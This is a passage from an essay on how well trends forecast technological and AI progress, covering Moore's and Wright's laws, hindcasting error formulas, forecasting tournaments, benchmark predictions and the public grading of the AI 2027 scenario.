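In 1975, before the old trend failed, Moore revised the forecast. He had split the growth into its causes, which were larger chips, smaller components and cleverer layouts. He saw that the gains from cleverer layouts were nearly used up, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, yearly doubling gives 67 million in 1985, while doubling every two years gives about 2 million. Memory chips of the mid-1980s stored about a million bits, with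 one transistor and one capacitor for each bit, so they had about 2 million components, matching the revised forecast.

The team behind AI 2027 has replaced its measure several times, and under Lakatos's test each replacement should be judged by what it predicts. Under the August 2026 method, if coding uplift was 2 in August and the excess over 1 doubles every five months, uplift should be 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. The next surveys of Anthropic's staff can check this. In November, Lifland and colleagues also gave individual estimates of between 35% and 65% for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it doesn't arrive, one missed forecast at those odds will prove little, but the team's forecasts will be hard to defend if progress on its own measures has stalled as well.

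### Hiding the later years

Out-of-sample tests let researchers check a forecasting rule without waiting for new data. In hindcasting, they use only the data up to some past year to forecast the years that followed. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts for 2014 to 2018. All the later counts fell within the margins of error.

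Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran such tests on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. Each had between 10 and 39 years of data on cost and production. They compared six rules:

| Rule | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore's law, in a general form | The date |
| Wright's law | Total units made so far |
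| Wright's law with a lag | Total units made up to the year before |
| Goddard | Units made this year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total units and this year's units |
| Nordhaus | The date and total units |

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The Nordhaus rule fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on the hidden years, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison for overfitting. They suspect that the rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which also has an extra parameter and did worse over long periods, overfits to a lesser degree.

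Moore's and Wright's laws sound quite different, since one depends on the calendar and the other on effort. Nagy and colleagues confirmed an old explanation for why they forecast almost equally well. Suppose that cost falls exponentially, c = B × e^(−mt), and total production grows exponentially, x = A × e^(gt). Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

c = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

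which is Wright's law. The two laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its old pace, and that was rare in these records. The same difficulty affects trends in AI. Ability, spending and computing power have all grown quickly together, so a chart of ability against the date can't show what would happen if spending stalled.

### How far ahead a short record reaches

Forecast errors also grow with distance, and it is possible to calculate how fast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks don't wear off. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the error has two sources:

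1. The τ future shocks add up. Each has variance K², so their sum has variance τK².
2. The estimated drift is the average of m past changes, so its error has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies that error by τ, and therefore its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m). The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. This raises the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5:

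| With m = 5 | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, τ | 5 | 20 |
| Error in the drift, τ²/5 | 5 | 80 |
| Sum | 10 | 100 |
| Sum with the factor of 2 | 20 | 200 |

A twenty-year forecast has ten times the squared error of a five-year forecast, and four fifths of the twenty-year squared error comes from not knowing the drift.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from six years of data. As predicted, the errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and when they added a parameter to allow for that, the formula matched the data.

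An error of a given size matters less when a technology's cost is falling faster. Solar modules have a K of 0.15 and get about 10% cheaper a year. A twenty-year forecast based on five yearly changes has a typical error of 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 4.5, while the cost is expected to fall only 7.4-fold. For transistors the typical error is a factor of 11, but their cost is expected to fall 22,000-fold, so the forecast is still informative.

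AI trends are more like transistors. As an illustration, take a time horizon that doubles 1.9 times in an average year, its pace since 2019, and suppose that a typical year strays from the average by one doubling. With six years of data, the formula gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | Error in doublings | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 7 months |
| 5 | 3.0 | 19 months |
| 10 | 5.2 | 33 months |

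If good and bad years came in runs, these errors would be about 40% larger. Even with that increase, the error at five years is no larger than the 28 months that separated Lifland's and Jurkovic's targets for a superhuman coder under a constant doubling time. For a five-year forecast, the bridge assumption therefore matters at least as much as the noise in the trend.

In the formula, m is the length of the record in years. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values of the record, because the changes in between cancel out. Testing thirty AI models from the last two years reduces measurement error, but it improves the estimate of the long-run pace little more than testing one model at each end. A forecaster who uses only those two years has a typical error of 4.2 doublings at five years, instead of 3.0.

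Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test properly. In AI, however, METR's trend since 2023 came much closer to its November 2026 figure than its longer trend since 2019 did. A forecaster can't know in advance whether a longer or shorter record will do better, which is a good reason to publish both forecasts.

### Only the trends that lasted

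One objection to using Moore's law as evidence that trends continue is that it is famous because it lasted. Trends that stop after a few years are usually forgotten, so a list of well-known trends is mostly a list of trends that lasted. A few failures do become famous, such as von Foerster's doomsday forecast and the 3.4-month doubling of training compute.

The large studies only partly avoid this problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, among them crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged improvement on the full record, including the years their tests then hid, which a forecaster in 1975 could not have done. They report that their results change little when they vary which data they include. But products abandoned early have no long price record, so they could not be included by Nagy and colleagues,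 who required at least ten unbroken years of data.

Choosing the questions first and waiting for the answers is a better test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the expert panel, held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple program that extended the current trend, though the median was much more accurate than a typical individual.

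Nobody had chosen those questions for having trends that would last, and some trends fell short of forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Many questions were easy for the program because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result still shows that extending a trend is hard to beat even when nobody has chosen the trend for its success.

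### Experts, superforecasters and benchmarks

On AI, the tournament's forecasters were far too cautious. The institute compared the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
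| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were further off on green technology. The experts seem to have known more about how fast AI was moving and to have been more hopeful about the other fields.

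The 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed drew a different crowd. Most had some experience in AI but no more than five years of it, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were good on tests and poor on money:

| | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
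| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, with scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who answered late had a much easier task. On Cybench, the test with the worst forecasts, some forecasters reasoned about how hard the test looked instead of extending its trend. On revenue, many extended a trend of two- to threefold annual growth, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

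The forecasters in the institute's 2026 panel made a similar mistake. When their survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of December and superforecasters 3.5. The trend gave 3.7 hours at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and 5.8 hours at the doubling time since 2023, so the panel had in effect forecast the slower trend. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

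An earlier wave of forecasts was less accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. AI solved 53% by the end of 2025.

That last figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, where he scores his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% in September. He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also hadn't realized that on a test scored in percent, a rise from 2%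 to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd found that only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Progress was unusually fast in the period he scored, though, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate. Ajeya Cotra's time-horizon forecast for 2026 was also too low, even though she had deliberately gone above the long-run trend. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a similar survey for 2026, but its results won't be available until the end of the year.

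### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario gave figures for 2025 and 2026, and the team has graded them in public. Lifland and Kokotajlo score each one as a pace, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the story. Their overall figure of 65% for 2025 hides a wide spread:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
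- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the story's $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading company.
- The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real lead was two months at most.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, which gives 58% to 66%, and explained why they chose this method. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen are about computing power.

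In August Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They had also removed older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so some of the rise may come from dropping the SWE-bench miss. They listed new misses, including the story's prediction that the Chinese government would combine its AI companies into one effort by mid-2026, of which there was no sign. Revenue grew faster than the story predicted. Todd notes that the story had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

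The team's 2025 time horizon forecast for the end of 2026 will probably prove far too high. In February, METR's 80% horizon was growing slightly faster than a central path through the team's model, which reached about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by December 2026. If the 80% horizon is again a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's November figure for 50% success puts it at about 10 hours. The gap is 3.6 doublings, or about a year of growth at the current pace.

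The team uses these grades to estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the story, then stretches the remaining dates to match. At a pace of 75%, this puts an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The method works if the story has the right events in the right order. But the pace is a free parameter that the team resets at each grading, so a wrong story could be mistaken for a slow one for a long time. Items with different paces are more informative, because no single pace can fit both a revenue figure that is far ahead and a horizon that is a year behind.

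### Dates for broad events

In 1965, the year of Moore's article, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Unlike Moore, who had extended a measured trend, Simon had no measured quantity to support his date. In 1985, machines could do very little of the work people did.

Many people made forecasts like Simon's. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. This pattern may reflect forecasters' preference for dates near enough to be interesting but too far off to embarrass them. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but Katja Grace of the research group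 AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed.

Kurzweil is unusual in having made many forecasts specific enough to check. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions about 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited on the forum LessWrong put the share at roughly half. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them clearly false. Much of the disagreement over the 2009 predictions comes from their wording. For example, Kurzweil and a volunteer could see the same evidence and disagree about whether a device was common. Kurzweil's best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, are still in the future.

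Forecasts of broad events have also been far too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, which tests measure, and having new ideas, so his bridge assumption was wrong in the opposite direction from Simon's.

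Most of the important dates forecast for AI have not yet been scored. The earliest are Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 and the AI 2027 team's forecast of an AI researcher in 2027. The median expert on the institute's panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, that expert expects it around 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039.

Accuracy in forecasting next year's numbers hasn't yet shown whose predicted dates for human-level AI to believe. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the tests as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk. The institute will score the next group of questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance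 at 1% and experts at 9%.
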